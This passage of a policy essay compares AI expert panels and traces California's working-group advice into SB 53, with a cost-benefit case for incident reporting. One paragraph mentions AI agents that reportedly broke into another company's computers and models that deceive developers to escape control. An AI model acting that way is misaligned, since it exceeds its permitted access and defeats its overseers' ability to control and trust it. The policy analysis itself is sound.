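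These objections concerned who was doing the work, not how the panel would describe a disagreement, so no form of report could have answered them. The panel had not yet met, so it had no text to criticise. The United States had already spoken against the UN's plans at the Security Council in September 2025, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts.

The climate panel's history suggests that Washington would not have accepted an AI panel just because it could control the wording. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, yet in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it.

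A different kind of report might still help governments cooperate on narrower issues. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). An official with that view could use a list of documented incidents more easily than a chapter that mixes incidents with predictions.

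The administration opposed the panel, but it evidently sees some danger in advanced AI and wants to assess that danger itself. That same month, Trump signed an order creating a classified process to identify the most capable models and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

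### One disagreement, opposite conclusions

In a speech in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He acknowledged that some experts thought this would never happen, but argued that governments should prepare for it however unlikely it was, because the consequences would be so serious. He announced a public institute to test AI models and proposed the international panel that Bengio went on to lead.

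Sunak also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. His two conclusions are consistent if testing takes little effort and premature law does a lot of harm. But ministers could have quoted different parts of his speech to support either strict rules or none.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reasoned similarly in September 2024 about SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Shortly before his decision, he publicly asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said he could not solve for everything. He then vetoed the bill, partly on the grounds that it was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. He also wrote in his veto message that the state must not wait for a major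 catastrophe before acting.

Sunak spoke before Bengio's team had published anything. Newsom made his decision four months after the team's interim report, but he was judging a bill, not the report. Neither case therefore shows how officials respond to a panel's description of a dispute. But both show that an honest account of disagreement will not settle what a government should do. Officials also need to know how bad each mistake would be, and a panel can help by estimating that separately.

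### From California's report to SB 53

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led directly to the California working group. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. Bengio, who had supported it, reviewed the group's draft. The group took no position on any particular bill and did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It said it was uncertain whether people who predict the most extreme risks would prove right, but that inaction would have extremely serious consequences if they did.

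Bommasani and his co-authors then asked what the state could do while that uncertainty lasted. They drew on industries that had known more than the public, such as tobacco companies, which had evidence that smoking was deadly long before they admitted it. Better disclosure would have let others examine that evidence sooner. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, whether their private test results are alarming or reassuring.

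The group published its final report in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. It dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing. In July he expanded it to cover transparency and incident reporting, and cited the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| The working group's advice | What became of it in SB 53 |
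|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices and test results | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new advanced model |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on assessing or managing critical risks |
| Report harmful incidents to the government | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days |
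| Encourage independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | No compulsory outside audit and no such protection; developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Avoid relying only on computing power to decide which companies the rules cover | A threshold for computing power, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties; the state reviews the definitions every year |

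The lack of audits weakens the disclosure rules. The UN panel complained in 2026 that companies set their own thresholds for dangerous models without external verification. SB 53 largely leaves this unchanged, although companies must now publish their thresholds and can be penalized for not following their own plans.

The legislators also had to define catastrophe, and they set the threshold far below global mass death. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through certain causes such as weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades control. Someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction can easily believe that an incident of this size might happen.

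### Why both camps can support reporting

A rule that produces information can be worthwhile to people with very different estimates of the danger if it is cheap enough. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a $20 million reporting system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20% would value that protection at 0.2 × 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $200 million. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would value it at $1 million, which is less than the system costs.

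The sceptic therefore needs another reason to pay the remaining $19 million. Incident reports can provide one because they also reveal fraud, hacking and ordinary faults, and may show that the feared behaviour is rare. The claim that such rules are worth having whichever side is right depends on these additional benefits.

By contrast, if a ban cost $50 billion and halved the chance of disaster, the worried person would value the protection at $100 billion and the sceptic at $0.5 billion. They could not agree on the ban without first narrowing their dispute about the probability of disaster. A panel that recommends reporting should say that it has postponed that dispute.

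Lawmakers who write a reporting rule also have to decide which dangers it should cover. SB 53 covers four kinds of critical incident, and three of them involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the developer might have to report it only if the agent had also been deceptive. Researchers who consider such break-ins the most useful early warnings would want a broader definition.

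Governments also need matching definitions to compare incidents. According to Tanner and colleagues, New York and California have coordinated on theirs, and SB 53's reporting provisions draw on both the California report and the International AI Safety Report.

### How much the form of a report mattered

The UN panel published what its members broadly agreed on, while Bengio's team described a dispute. Both reports led to headlines about disaster, based on what Bengio said at launch. This suggests that journalists rely more on the speaker than on whether a report presents agreement or dispute. But the evidence is only a few agency stories, and since Bengio spoke for both reports, the similarity may reflect how he talks.

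California's panel is the only one of these whose advice clearly helped shape a new law, but the way the panel handled disagreement may not be the reason. The governor who signed the law had commissioned the report, a senator had a bill ready to amend, and several leading AI companies already published safety plans voluntarily. The same recommendations might have failed in a state whose governor had not asked for them.

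No government received the same evidence in two forms, so it is impossible to know whether discussions in Geneva would have covered loss of control at greater length if the UN panel had printed its members' estimates, or whether California would have passed a stricter law after an expert vote with signed dissents. The American case is the clearest. The US government rejected the UN panel before the panel had written anything, so the decision could not have been a response to how the panel reported disagreement.
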